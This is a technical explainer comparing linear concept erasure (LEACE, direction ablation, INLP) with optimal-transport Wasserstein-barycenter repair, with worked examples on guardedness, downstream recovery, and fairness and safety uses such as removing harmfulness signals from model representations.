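# What optimal-transport concept removal guarantees compared with linear erasure, and what this means for safety behaviors

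## What does it mean to remove a concept from a model's internal representations?

Concept removal, or concept erasure, means editing a neural network's internal vectors so that they no longer carry information about a chosen property of the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes or whether a user's request is harmful. One approach deletes a direction from these vectors. Its best-known form, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the smallest edit of its kind that prevents every linear predictor from detecting the property. Another approach uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. It shifts the vectors of inputs with and without the property onto one common distribution, a kind of average called the Wasserstein barycenter. Both approaches come with proofs, but they prove different guarantees,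 because "removed" can mean several conditions of very different strength.

Transport repair comes from fairness research on tables of personal data. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) asked whether anyone could predict a protected attribute such as race or sex from the rest of a dataset. If so, they altered the remaining attributes, one at a time, until each had the same distribution in every group. Erasure by direction comes from work on word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) identified a gender subspace and aimed to make gender-neutral words such as "nurse" equally distant from "he" and "she".

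### Representations, concept labels and predictors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. This vector is called a representation, though many papers call it an "activation" or "hidden state". Training determines what the individual numbers mean, and their meaning is usually hard to work out by looking at them.

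To test whether representations carry a concept, a researcher needs a concept label and a predictor. The concept label, Z, is 1 if an input has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor is any function trained to guess Z from the representation. A linear predictor, or linear probe, only computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, dates the heyday of such probes to 2016–2019, when researchers used them to test whether a layer held information about properties such as syntactic category or sentence length.

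The standard fairness example uses short biographies, each labeled with the person's gender and profession. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) turned each biography into one vector from the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained a linear classifier to predict the profession. Before any erasure, the rate at which the classifier correctly recognized members of a profession differed between women and men by 0.198 on the paper's summary measure. The gap also followed the stereotype, with a correlation of 0.867 across professions between the gap and the share of women in the profession. The classifier was given no gender labels, but the vectors contained enough information about gender to produce the gap. Here Z is gender, and the hope is that removing it will prevent anything later built on the vectors from depending on it.

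For the safety example, let Z be whether a request is harmful. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in 18 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the same model after further training as an assistant. The probes already worked on the base models and did not get systematically better after the further training. But in all 18 pairs, the model's computation favored refusing harmful prompts more strongly after that training. So whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it are separate targets for removal, and an edit that removes one may leave the other in place.

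A developer may also want to keep information about harm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small predictors on the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Guardedness

If a probe trained on the edited biography vectors fails to predict gender, the edit may have removed gender, or the probe may be a poor one. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, but this doesn't show that the model fails to represent the purpose of long prompts. A useful definition of removal therefore has to cover every predictor of a stated kind, including the best.

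Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, supplied one under the name guardedness, and Belrose and colleagues put it in a slightly more general form. A representation guards a concept against a class of predictors if no predictor in the class does better than the best constant guess. The constant guess is what remains to someone who never sees the representation. If 70 percent of inputs have the property, the best constant guess is to assign every input a probability of 70 percent. (This is under cross-entropy, the usual penalty for misplaced probabilities.)

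The definition has a compact mathematical form. For a class of predictors V, let H_V(Z) be the lowest average loss that a constant guess can reach, and let H_V(Z | X) be the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach, or approach, when they receive the representation X. The difference is

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced this quantity to measure the information that a limited observer can use. Exact guardedness means that the quantity is zero. Ravfogel and colleagues also allow an approximate version, in which it stays below some small number.

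The meaning of a removal guarantee depends mostly on V, the class of predictors it covers. Adding predictors to V can only expose more of the concept, and a guarantee against one class gives no assurance about predictors outside it. If V contains only linear predictors, the condition is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under any convex loss. If V contains all predictors, Xu and colleagues show that I_V becomes Shannon's mutual information, the ordinary measure of statistical dependence. It is zero only under independence, when the representation has the same distribution whatever the concept label. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) states the same fact in terms of fairness. No classifier can tell two groups apart better than chance, counting errors in each group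 equally, if and only if the groups have the same distribution.

A representation can guard a concept perfectly against linear predictors and still reveal it perfectly to a predictor that can multiply coordinates. In a small example adapted from Ravfogel and colleagues, representations have two coordinates and form four equally common clusters. Inputs with the concept sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and inputs without it sit at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to the origin, and equal averages are all that linear guardedness requires. Yet the product of the two coordinates is +1 for every input with the concept and −1 for every input without it.

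Linear guardedness covers only convex losses, and plain accuracy is not one, so a linear rule can still beat a constant guess in accuracy. In the four-cluster example, a rule that answers "concept present" when the coordinates sum to more than 1 is right about three clusters out of four, while a constant answer is right about two. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. Even when the group averages are equal, a linear score can still be useful by that measure.

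Replacing every representation with a vector of zeros achieves guardedness, because the result is fully independent of the concept, but it ruins the model. Any serious method therefore also tries to keep everything else. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) includes this goal in its definition of perfect nonlinear guardedness. The new representation must be independent of the concept and must retain as much information about the original as any function of the original that is independent of the concept. Removing a concept can conflict with keeping everything else. If profession and gender are correlated in the data, some of the information a vector contains about profession is also evidence about gender, so no edit can keep all of the first while removing all of the second.

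### What later computation can do with an edited representation

After an edit at one layer, the rest of the model computes with the edited representation. By the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from that representation alone can contain more information about the concept than the representation itself does. So if the edited representation is independent of the concept, everything computed from it alone is also independent of the concept.

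"Information" here means mutual information, which measures what the widest class of predictors could extract. The inequality can fail for narrower classes. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext has as much Shannon information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could work out either from the other, but it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decryption adds no Shannon information but makes much of it usable. The nonlinear layers of a neural network can have the same effect, turning traces of a concept that no linear probe could use into a form that a linear probe can use.

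Ravfogel and colleagues showed that this can happen even when only a classifier with linear scores follows the edit. Earlier work had assumed that if such a classifier was trained on linearly guarded vectors for another task, its predictions could not reveal the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this for classifiers with two possible outputs, under a restriction on the family of predictors, but they found that the four clusters give a counterexample for classifiers with more outputs. The boundary between any two classes of a four-way classifier is a straight line, so the classifier can learn to predict which quadrant a point lies in, and the quadrant reveals the concept.

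The inequality applies only to what is computed from the concept-independent vector alone. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, later layers compute each token's vector partly from the vectors of other tokens. If one vector is independent of the concept but its neighbors are not, the inequality does not guarantee that what the model computes from all of them together is also independent of the concept.

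### Four routes of recovery

Downstream recovery means getting the removed concept back from the information that remains. It can happen through a linear probe, a nonlinear predictor, further training, or other parts of the model or other data that still carry the concept. A proof about one kind of recovery doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

Linear guardedness blocks linear probes by definition. But an eraser has to estimate averages from a sample, and He and colleagues note that the guarantee holds on that sample and not automatically on new data. A linear probe trained to the optimum on the sample used to fit LEACE scores exactly at chance by construction, so its failure doesn't show whether the erasure works on new data.

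*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes existing erasers as still vulnerable to nonlinear predictors. Simai and colleagues observe that nonlinear methods remove more in experiments but mostly lack proofs, which leaves users unsure whether the concept is gone or merely harder to recover. No predictor can recover a concept from a representation that is statistically independent of it. Simai and colleagues' own guarantee applies to representations that attain this independence, but they say training may not achieve it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that stopping a general nonlinear adversary without damaging the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose, since in the worst case a vector could hold the concept in encrypted form.

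Other parts of the model can restore information that an edit removed. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out the directions they used. They then trained new probes on the layers after it. When the edit was in the first seven layers, the new probes' accuracy was only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points below normal. Edits in the second part of the network lowered it by 16.57 to 46.39 points. When the word itself was hidden from the model, the pattern reversed and early edits were harder to undo. The experiment does not establish what caused the recovery. Later layers may have converted nonlinear information that the edit left behind into linear form, or drawn on BERT's special marker tokens, which were not edited.

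Rupa and Andy (2026) report a related result for memorized text in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. They measured how much better a probe separates memorized passages from paraphrases than two sets of paraphrases from each other. Projecting out the probe's direction at one depth reduced this advantage there from 0.643 to 0.161, but part of the signal persisted deeper in the network. The model still recited the passages almost as well as before, so the direction that best revealed the memorization was not causing the recitation.

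Outside data, like an unedited layer, can make a removed concept detectable again. He and colleagues studied representations of chest X-rays used to diagnose a collapsed lung, and tried to remove information about whether the patient had a chest tube. The tube and the diagnosis are strongly associated because a tube is a treatment for the condition. After LEACE, a probe across all patients predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the probe could still detect the tube. Even making the representation fully independent of the tube would not rule this out in principle, because the representation and diagnosis together could still carry information about the tube that the diagnosis alone does not.

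Every guarantee above applies to one fixed distribution of vectors. Further training changes the model's weights and so produces a new distribution, which the guarantees do not cover. The inputs also still contain the concept, since changing BERT's last layer does not remove the word "she" from a biography. Rupa and Andy cite work on unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget particular content, in which harmless fine-tuning on other material restored content that had seemed gone.

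## What does erasing a linear direction guarantee?

Linear guardedness is a condition on every linear predictor and every convex loss, but the central theorem of *LEACE* reduces it to a single check. A representation linearly guards a concept exactly when inputs with the concept and inputs without it have the same average representation. Deleting the right direction can make these averages equal. But the two groups can still differ in other ways, such as how widely they spread, and a nonlinear predictor can use those differences.

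### Four equivalent conditions

Take a concept that is either present (Z = 1) or absent (Z = 0), and let δ be the average representation of inputs with the concept minus the average of inputs without it. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor beats the best constant guess at Z under any convex loss (linear guardedness).
- The two groups have the same average representation, so δ = 0.
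- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with Z.
- Every linear classifier satisfies statistical parity.

The theorem holds for any concept Z, such as gender or refusal. Z can have more than two values, in which case all the class averages must be equal.

The last condition, statistical parity, is weaker here than in fairness research, where it usually means that a classifier reaches each decision equally often in both groups. Here it requires only that both groups have the same average score, where the score is the weighted sum before a threshold is applied. In the four-cluster example, adding the coordinates gives scores of 2 and −2 for inputs with the concept and 0 for all the others, so both groups average 0. Yet a classifier that answers "yes" when the score is above 1 does so for half of the inputs with the concept and for none of the others.

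Equal averages and zero covariance are the same condition because of an identity that EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, derives in a blog post on a variant of the method:

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p) δ,

where p is the share of inputs with the concept. As long as both groups occur, p(1 − p) is positive, so the covariance vanishes exactly when δ does.

Equal averages are enough for guardedness because of Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is never lower than the function's value at the average). Let a linear predictor give each input x the score s(x) = w·x + b, and let L(s, z) be the loss for that score when the true label is z.

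1. Within one group, replace every input's score with the group's average score. By Jensen's inequality, this cannot raise the group's average loss: E[L(s(X), z) | Z = z] ≥ L(E[s(X) | Z = z], z).
2. Because the predictor is linear, the group's average score is simply the score of its average representation, w·E[X | Z = z] + b.
3. Both groups have the same average representation μ, so after the replacement every input has the score w·μ + b. That is a constant guess.

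Any linear predictor therefore does no better than some constant guess, and so no better than the best one.

The rule that gets three of the four clusters right doesn't contradict this. It is a linear predictor whose score is the sum of the coordinates minus 1. Under the logistic loss (cross-entropy for a two-way label), each of the three correct clusters has a loss of 0.31, but the fourth has a score of −3 and a loss of 3.05. The average loss is 1.00, compared with 0.69 for a constant fifty-fifty guess. Shrinking the scores reduces the loss, but never below 0.69.

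The converse, that guardedness requires equal averages, can be proved using cross-entropy loss alone. If we give the best constant predictor a small weight vector w, the loss changes by −w·Cov(X, Z) to first order. If the covariance isn't zero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss below that of the constant predictor. So if no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor under cross-entropy, the averages are equal, and no linear predictor can beat it under any other convex loss either. Logistic regression is therefore enough to test whether a linear predictor can still use any information about the concept.

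An earlier EleutherAI post describes which linear predictors can beat the constant guess, for convex losses that never rise as the score moves toward the correct answer. The weights of any such predictor have a positive inner product with δ, and any weights with a positive inner product with δ can beat the constant guess after suitable rescaling and shifting. When δ is zero, no such weights exist, so no linear predictor beats the constant guess.

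### Which direction to delete

Direction ablation subtracts from each representation its component along a chosen unit vector u:

x → x − (x·u)u.

The class averages change by the same rule, so afterwards they differ by δ − (δ·u)u. If they differed to begin with, this is zero only when u is parallel to δ. The difference of the class averages is therefore the only single vector whose removal achieves linear guardedness for a binary concept in one step.

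A trained classifier's weights can be a poor choice of direction to erase, even though the classifier uses them to detect the concept, because they can point away from δ, the difference between the two groups' averages. Suppose half of the inputs have the concept, δ = (2, 0), and the pooled representations have covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The averages differ only in the first coordinate, x1, but the best least-squares classifier also uses x2. Its weights point along (2, −1) because x1 and x2 are correlated, so subtracting some of x2 cancels variation in x1 that is unrelated to the concept.

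Projecting out (2, −1) leaves group averages that differ by (0.4, 0.8). If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the accuracy of the best linear rule drops from 92 percent to 61 percent. Projecting out δ instead lowers it to 50 percent. One could train another classifier on what remains and project out its weights too, but in this two-dimensional example that would map every input to the same point.

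Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method behind the *Amnesic Probing* experiments on BERT, works in such rounds. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that one round is not enough because several directions can each capture part of the relation between the representation and the concept, so a new classifier trained after that round can often still predict the concept better than chance.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) traces the difficulty to the classifier. INLP mainly used support vector machines, which find the widest gap between two groups. Their weights depend on the points near that gap and may not reflect the interior of each group, where most of the data may lie. On word embeddings, INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds to stop linear classifiers from detecting gender. Projecting out the mean difference took one round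 and changed each word's neighborhood less. INLP did score better on some tests of word similarity and bias, but adding random projections after the mean projection gave the same improvements, so they aren't evidence that INLP's extra rounds removed gender more precisely.

The extra rounds can also distort conclusions about a model. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with both INLP and LEACE. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from the vectors, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech after INLP. INLP harmed BERT's word predictions most when applied at layer 6, which would suggest that the model relies on part of speech there. LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and harmed predictions most at layer 11.

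### The smallest edit

Ablating δ achieves guardedness, but it moves representations further than necessary. An affine edit, r(x) = Px + b, multiplies the representation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b. It changes the difference between the group averages from δ to Pδ, so it achieves guardedness exactly when Pδ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the zero matrix, which erases everything. LEACE is the affine edit that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖².

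We can find this edit by hand in the two-dimensional example, with both coordinates measured from their overall averages. Since δ = (2, 0), the condition Pδ = 0 means that the output cannot depend on x1, so it must have the form (a·x2, c·x2). Setting c = 1 leaves the second coordinate unchanged and adds no error. The first coordinate should stay as close as possible to the old x1, so the best a is the slope from regressing x1 on x2. This is their covariance divided by the variance of x2, or 1/2, and the remaining mean squared error is 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. Ablation sets a to 0, so its error is the full variance of x1, which is 2.

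| Edit | Where the point (x1, x2) goes | Difference of averages afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the classifier's weights | (0.2·x1 + 0.4·x2, 0.4·x1 + 0.8·x2) | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 |
| Project out the mean difference | (0, x2) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (x2/2, x2) | (0, 0) | 1.5 |

In higher dimensions, the same idea is to keep, for each coordinate, the part that one can predict from quantities uncorrelated with Z. The difficulty is that uncorrelated quantities don't generally correspond to perpendicular vectors. LEACE gets around this by changing coordinates:

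1. **Whiten.** Subtract the overall average μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. The result has variance 1 in every direction, and two weighted sums of its coordinates are uncorrelated exactly when their weight vectors are perpendicular.
2. **Project.** In these coordinates, the mean difference is Wδ. Find each point's component along it. That component carries all of the correlation with Z.
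3. **Unwhiten.** Convert the component back to the original coordinates with W⁻¹ and subtract it from x.

In one line, with Π for the orthogonal projection onto the line through Wδ, this is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ Π W (x − μ).

If the representations don't vary in some directions, W has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place. For a binary concept, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

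The vector Σ⁻¹δ in the numerator is proportional to the weight vector of the least-squares classifier. LEACE thus uses the classifier's weights to calculate how much to subtract, but it subtracts along the mean difference δ. Ablating δ uses the mean difference for both the amount and the direction, and a round of INLP uses a classifier's weights for both. In the example, LEACE subtracts (x1/2 − x2/4) times δ = (2, 0), which leaves x2/2 in the first coordinate, as before.

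Orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a line fixed in advance, here the vertical line x1 = 0, but choosing a different line can make the average edit smaller. Guardedness requires only that points move horizontally and that the result not depend on x1, so they may land on any line that isn't horizontal. LEACE moves them onto the tilted line x1 = x2/2. This projection is called oblique because the movement isn't perpendicular to the line. Some points move further than under ablation. For example, (2, −2) goes to (−1, −2), a distance of 3 instead of 2. But (2, 2) moves only 1 instead of 2, and because the coordinates are positively correlated, the average change is smaller.

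Belrose and colleagues also prove that the same edit is the smallest under every mean squared distance that comes from an inner product, so computing it doesn't require deciding which coordinates matter more.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that ablation and LEACE coincide when the representations have zero mean and identity covariance. The binary formula implies that, more broadly, they coincide up to a constant shift whenever Σ⁻¹δ points along δ. Any shift arises because ablation in its usual form sets the component along δ to zero, while LEACE sets it to its average. The shift does not affect guardedness, but it changes the input to the rest of the model.

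A smaller edit doesn't necessarily preserve more information. In the example, ablation and LEACE both produce functions of x2 alone, and either output can be computed from the other. He et al. note that erasers that send the same direction to zero lead to identical predictions once an unregularized linear model is retrained to its optimum. LEACE's advantage is for computations that stay fixed, such as the model's later layers, which receive vectors closer to those they were trained on.

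### Damage to other features

The theorem does not guarantee that other features will be preserved. Suppose the model represents a feature we want to keep along a unit vector u, and we remove a direction v whose cosine with u is ρ. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the length of u after an orthogonal projection along v as √(1 − ρ²), so u loses one fifth of its length when ρ = 0.6. If u and v aren't parallel, an oblique map can remove v and preserve u exactly, but it must then stretch some other vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6 and about 7 at ρ = 0.99.

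When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, stretching made the vectors in some models grow without limit. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection that also achieves guardedness. The blend keeps the guarantee because both matrices send δ to zero, so any weighted average of them does too.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) use collateral damage to measure how much two concepts overlap in a representation. They erase one concept with LEACE and record how much worse a probe for the other becomes. Separating overlapping concepts before erasure raised accuracy on the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points across their datasets and erasers, with comparable leakage of the erased concept. This suggests that some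 of the damage comes from how the model arranges its features and isn't necessary for guardedness.

### Gender in BERT's biographies

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE by removing gender from the BERT biography vectors. They compared it with INLP and with RLACE, which searches for a projection by training it against a classifier. Only LEACE made a small edit that reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender. RLACE came close, but took about a hundred times longer.

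The effect on profession prediction was more mixed. Accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The gap between women and men shrank from 0.198 to 0.084, and its correlation with the share of women in a profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap widened to 0.158, about two thirds of the way back to its original size.

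This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. Linear guardedness equalizes average scores between genders over all biographies, while the gap compares decisions among people of the same profession. A classifier makes those decisions by picking the highest of many scores, which isn't a linear operation. To measure how much this step could reveal, Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE to hide gender in BERT's vectors from linear predictors, then trained classifiers to reveal gender through the class they chose. With four to eight classes, the choice revealed gender almost perfectly. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked far less, so the result shows what is possible rather than what typically happens.

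### The fitting sample and new data

Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, examined the effect of applying an eraser to the same data used to fit it. Projecting out the mean difference makes the two group averages in that data coincide exactly. Holding out one input then shifts its own group's average slightly away from it and leaves the other group's average unchanged. A classifier that picks the nearer average therefore gets the held-out input wrong, unless the input sits exactly on its group's average. This applies to every input in turn, so accuracy is 0 percent, whereas real independence would give about 50 percent for balanced groups.

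INLP had a similar effect in Johansson's experiments on documents with positive or negative sentiment. Cross-validated accuracy fell far below chance, and a document's nearest neighbor tended to have the opposite label. When the vectors had many more dimensions than there were documents, an algorithm that groups dissimilar items together often reconstructed the removed labels perfectly. Labels could be reconstructed even from random vectors unrelated to them, so the projection itself must have added the label information to the data.

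EleutherAI's claim that LEACE can never increase the mutual information between representation and concept assumes that the eraser is a fixed function. LEACE doesn't need an input's label to edit it, so the data-processing inequality then applies. In Johansson's case, the labels of those same inputs had determined the function, so the result doesn't conflict with EleutherAI's claim.

Fitting the eraser on separate data avoids the problem, as Johansson points out, but then the group averages of the edited data will differ slightly. He and colleagues show that, for a concept with a strong signal, the squared length of this difference in whitened coordinates grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. The same difference arises when someone edits a running model, because the model's future inputs were not in the fitting data.

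### What equal averages leave behind

Even with unlimited data, a linear classifier can be accurate when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose that on some coordinate, 90 percent of inputs with the concept sit at 1 and the rest at −9, while 90 percent of the others sit at −1 and the rest at 9. Both groups average zero, so the coordinate linearly guards the concept, yet a classifier that uses only the coordinate's sign is right 90 percent of the time. Haghighatkhah and colleagues knew that outliers could spoil their mean projection in this way, so they devised an alternative based on a many-dimensional version of the median, with a proven lower bound on the number of errors a linear classifier must make. They still recommended the mean in practice, because this median takes a great deal of computation in high dimensions.

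Exact guardedness at least rules out perfect accuracy, since groups that a straight boundary separates completely have different averages. Under approximate guardedness, a predictor can still be perfectly accurate. Ravfogel and colleagues describe one that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half, so it is always right even though its loss is almost the same as that of a constant guess.

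Differences in spread are a more basic limit on linear erasure. Suppose half of the inputs contain the concept. Inputs without it follow a normal distribution centered at (−1, 0), with variance 1 in both coordinates. Inputs with it follow a normal distribution centered at (1, 0), with variance 1 in x1 and 9 in x2. The coordinates are uncorrelated in each group. Before any edit, the sign of x1 alone correctly identifies whether the concept is present 84 percent of the time.

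The mean difference is (2, 0), so ablation sets x1 to zero. The overall covariance matrix is diagonal, so LEACE makes the same edit. Only x2 remains, and it averages zero in both groups, so a linear probe trained under a convex loss can do no better than predicting a 50% probability for every input. But x2 still has a standard deviation of 3 when the concept is present and 1 when it is absent, so values far from zero usually indicate the concept.

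The best cutoff is where the two bell curves cross, at x2² = (9/4)·ln 3, or |x2| ≈ 1.57. The rule "concept present if |x2| is above 1.57" correctly flags 60 percent of inputs with the concept and wrongly flags 12 percent of those without it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is about 74 percent. Even the linear rule "concept present if x2 is above 1.57" reaches 62 percent, because the guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy.

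A neural network can also compute the two-sided rule easily. Two standard units, one passing on x2 when it is positive and the other −x2 when x2 is negative, add up to |x2|, so a later layer could turn the difference in spread into a signal that a linear probe can detect. Applying LEACE again at the same point would change nothing, because the averages are already equal. Transport repair would also rescale x2 until both groups had the same spread.

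## What does optimal-transport repair guarantee?

Optimal-transport repair moves the representations of inputs with the concept, and those of inputs without it, onto one common distribution. Total repair, the version in which the match is exact, makes the representations independent of the concept, so no predictor of any kind can use them to guess the concept label better than by always guessing the same label. This is a much stronger guarantee than equal averages, but moving representations can destroy information that other tasks need. To limit the damage, the method moves them as little as possible.

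### Moving mass at the least cost

Imagine a distribution as a pile of sand. A transport plan for turning one pile into another specifies, for every location, how much of the sand there goes to each new location. Let the cost of a plan be the average squared distance that the sand travels. Optimal transport looks for the cheapest plan, and the Wasserstein distance W₂ between two distributions μ and ν is the square root of its cost:

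W₂²(μ, ν) = min over plans π of ∫ ‖x − y‖² dπ(x, y).

Suppose half of the mass sits at 0 and half at 1, and we need to move half to 2 and half to 3. Sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 gives a mean squared distance of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, while sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 gives (4 + 4)/2 = 4. Squaring penalizes long moves, so the optimal plan on a line preserves order, sending the lowest point to the lowest destination, the next lowest to the next, and so on.

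If the starting distribution has a density, the optimal plan sends each point to a single destination, and the function that does this is the optimal-transport map. The map is increasing in one dimension, and in several dimensions it is the gradient of a convex function, the nearest equivalent. Without a density there may be no such map. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a distribution concentrated on one point. No function can spread it into a bell curve, because a function gives each point only one destination, but a plan that splits the mass can.

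Normal distributions have an explicit map. To move a normal distribution with mean m and covariance Σ onto another with mean m′ and covariance Σ′, use

T(x) = m′ + A(x − m), where A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ′ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2).

When both covariance matrices are diagonal, this only shifts each coordinate and multiplies it by the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one.

### The barycenter

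Repair needs a common destination. Let μ₀ be the distribution of representations without the concept, μ₁ the distribution with it, and π₀ and π₁ the shares of inputs in the two groups. The Wasserstein barycenter is the distribution ν that minimizes

π₀ W₂²(μ₀, ν) + π₁ W₂²(μ₁, ν).

The barycenter minimizes the average squared distance to the groups' distributions, just as an ordinary mean minimizes the average squared distance to a set of numbers. If one group forms a bell curve around −5 and an equally large group forms the same curve around 5, their barycenter is a single bell curve around 0, whereas pooling the groups gives a distribution with two humps.

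The repair procedure is simple when the feature is a single number. Let F_s(x) be the share of group s with a value of at most x, and let F_s⁻¹(t), the group's quantile function, be the value at rank t.

1. Find the point's rank in its own group, t = F_s(x).
2. Look up the value at rank t in each group.
3. Replace x with the average of these values, weighted by the groups' shares: T_s(x) = π₀ F₀⁻¹(t) + π₁ F₁⁻¹(t).

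Suppose three inputs without the concept have the values 2, 4 and 6, and three inputs with it have the values 6, 10 and 20. Averaging the two groups' values at each rank gives 4, 7 and 13. The lowest value in each group becomes 4, the middle one 7 and the highest 13. Both groups now have the same values, and each input has kept its rank within its group.

In the original repair method, Feldman and colleagues took the median of the groups' quantile functions rather than their mean. The median minimizes the sum of distances instead of squared distances. With two groups, any value between the two quantiles minimizes that sum, so their equally weighted mean is also a median.

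They repair one attribute at a time, which isn't enough to hide a concept that shows only in how attributes combine. In the four-cluster example, the concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate taken alone is equally often 1 and −1 in both groups, so repairing the coordinates one by one changes nothing.

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, extended repair to whole vectors. With two groups, the barycenter takes little extra work once one has the optimal map T from the first group to the second. Moving each point x of the first group only part of the way, to π₀x + π₁T(x), produces the barycenter.

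In the four-cluster example, one optimal plan pairs (1, 1) with (1, −1) and (−1, −1) with (−1, 1). The midpoints are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so repair sends both groups to the same two points, at a mean squared cost of 1. LEACE would leave all four clusters where they are, because the group averages are already equal. (Pairing the clusters horizontally instead costs the same and gives a different barycenter. This cannot happen when the groups have densities.)

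The barycenter is hard to compute for more than two groups or for complicated distributions in many dimensions. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) compares a new solver with four neural-network solvers on fairness datasets.

### Why every predictor is at chance

The guarantee for total repair follows from an identity about balanced error, which is the average of a predictor's error rates on the two groups. A constant guess has a balanced error of 1/2, because it is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. This makes balanced error more informative than accuracy when the groups differ in size. If 90 percent of inputs have the concept, always answering "present" is 90 percent accurate, but its balanced error is still 1/2.

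del Barrio and colleagues prove that the lowest balanced error any predictor can reach is

(1 − TV(μ₀, μ₁)) / 2,

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The proof is short. Any predictor answers "present" for some set A of representations and "absent" for the rest. Its error rate is μ₀(A) among inputs without the concept and 1 − μ₁(A) among inputs with it, so its balanced error is

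½ [μ₀(A) + 1 − μ₁(A)] = ½ [1 − (μ₁(A) − μ₀(A))].

The best predictor answers "present" wherever the distribution with the concept has the higher density. This choice of A maximizes μ₁(A) − μ₀(A), and the maximum is the total variation distance.

The argument holds for A of any shape, so the identity covers linear probes, neural networks and predictors with unlimited computing power. Total repair makes the two distributions identical, so the total variation distance is 0 and the lowest balanced error is 1/2. Under independence, no predictor can beat the best constant guess on any loss function. This includes the loss for plain accuracy, which linear guardedness doesn't cover.

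By the data-processing inequality, the guarantee also covers everything computed from the repaired data alone. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) points out that the same is true of any upper bound on the remaining information.

Repairing each token's vector separately in a transformer has the same weakness as repairing attributes one by one, because two vectors may together reveal the concept even when each is independent of it.

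### The two-class example, repaired

In the last example in the discussion of linear erasure, the two normal distributions are centered at (−1, 0) without the concept and at (1, 0) with it. All variances are 1, except that x2 has variance 9 when the concept is present. Ablation did not remove this difference in variance.

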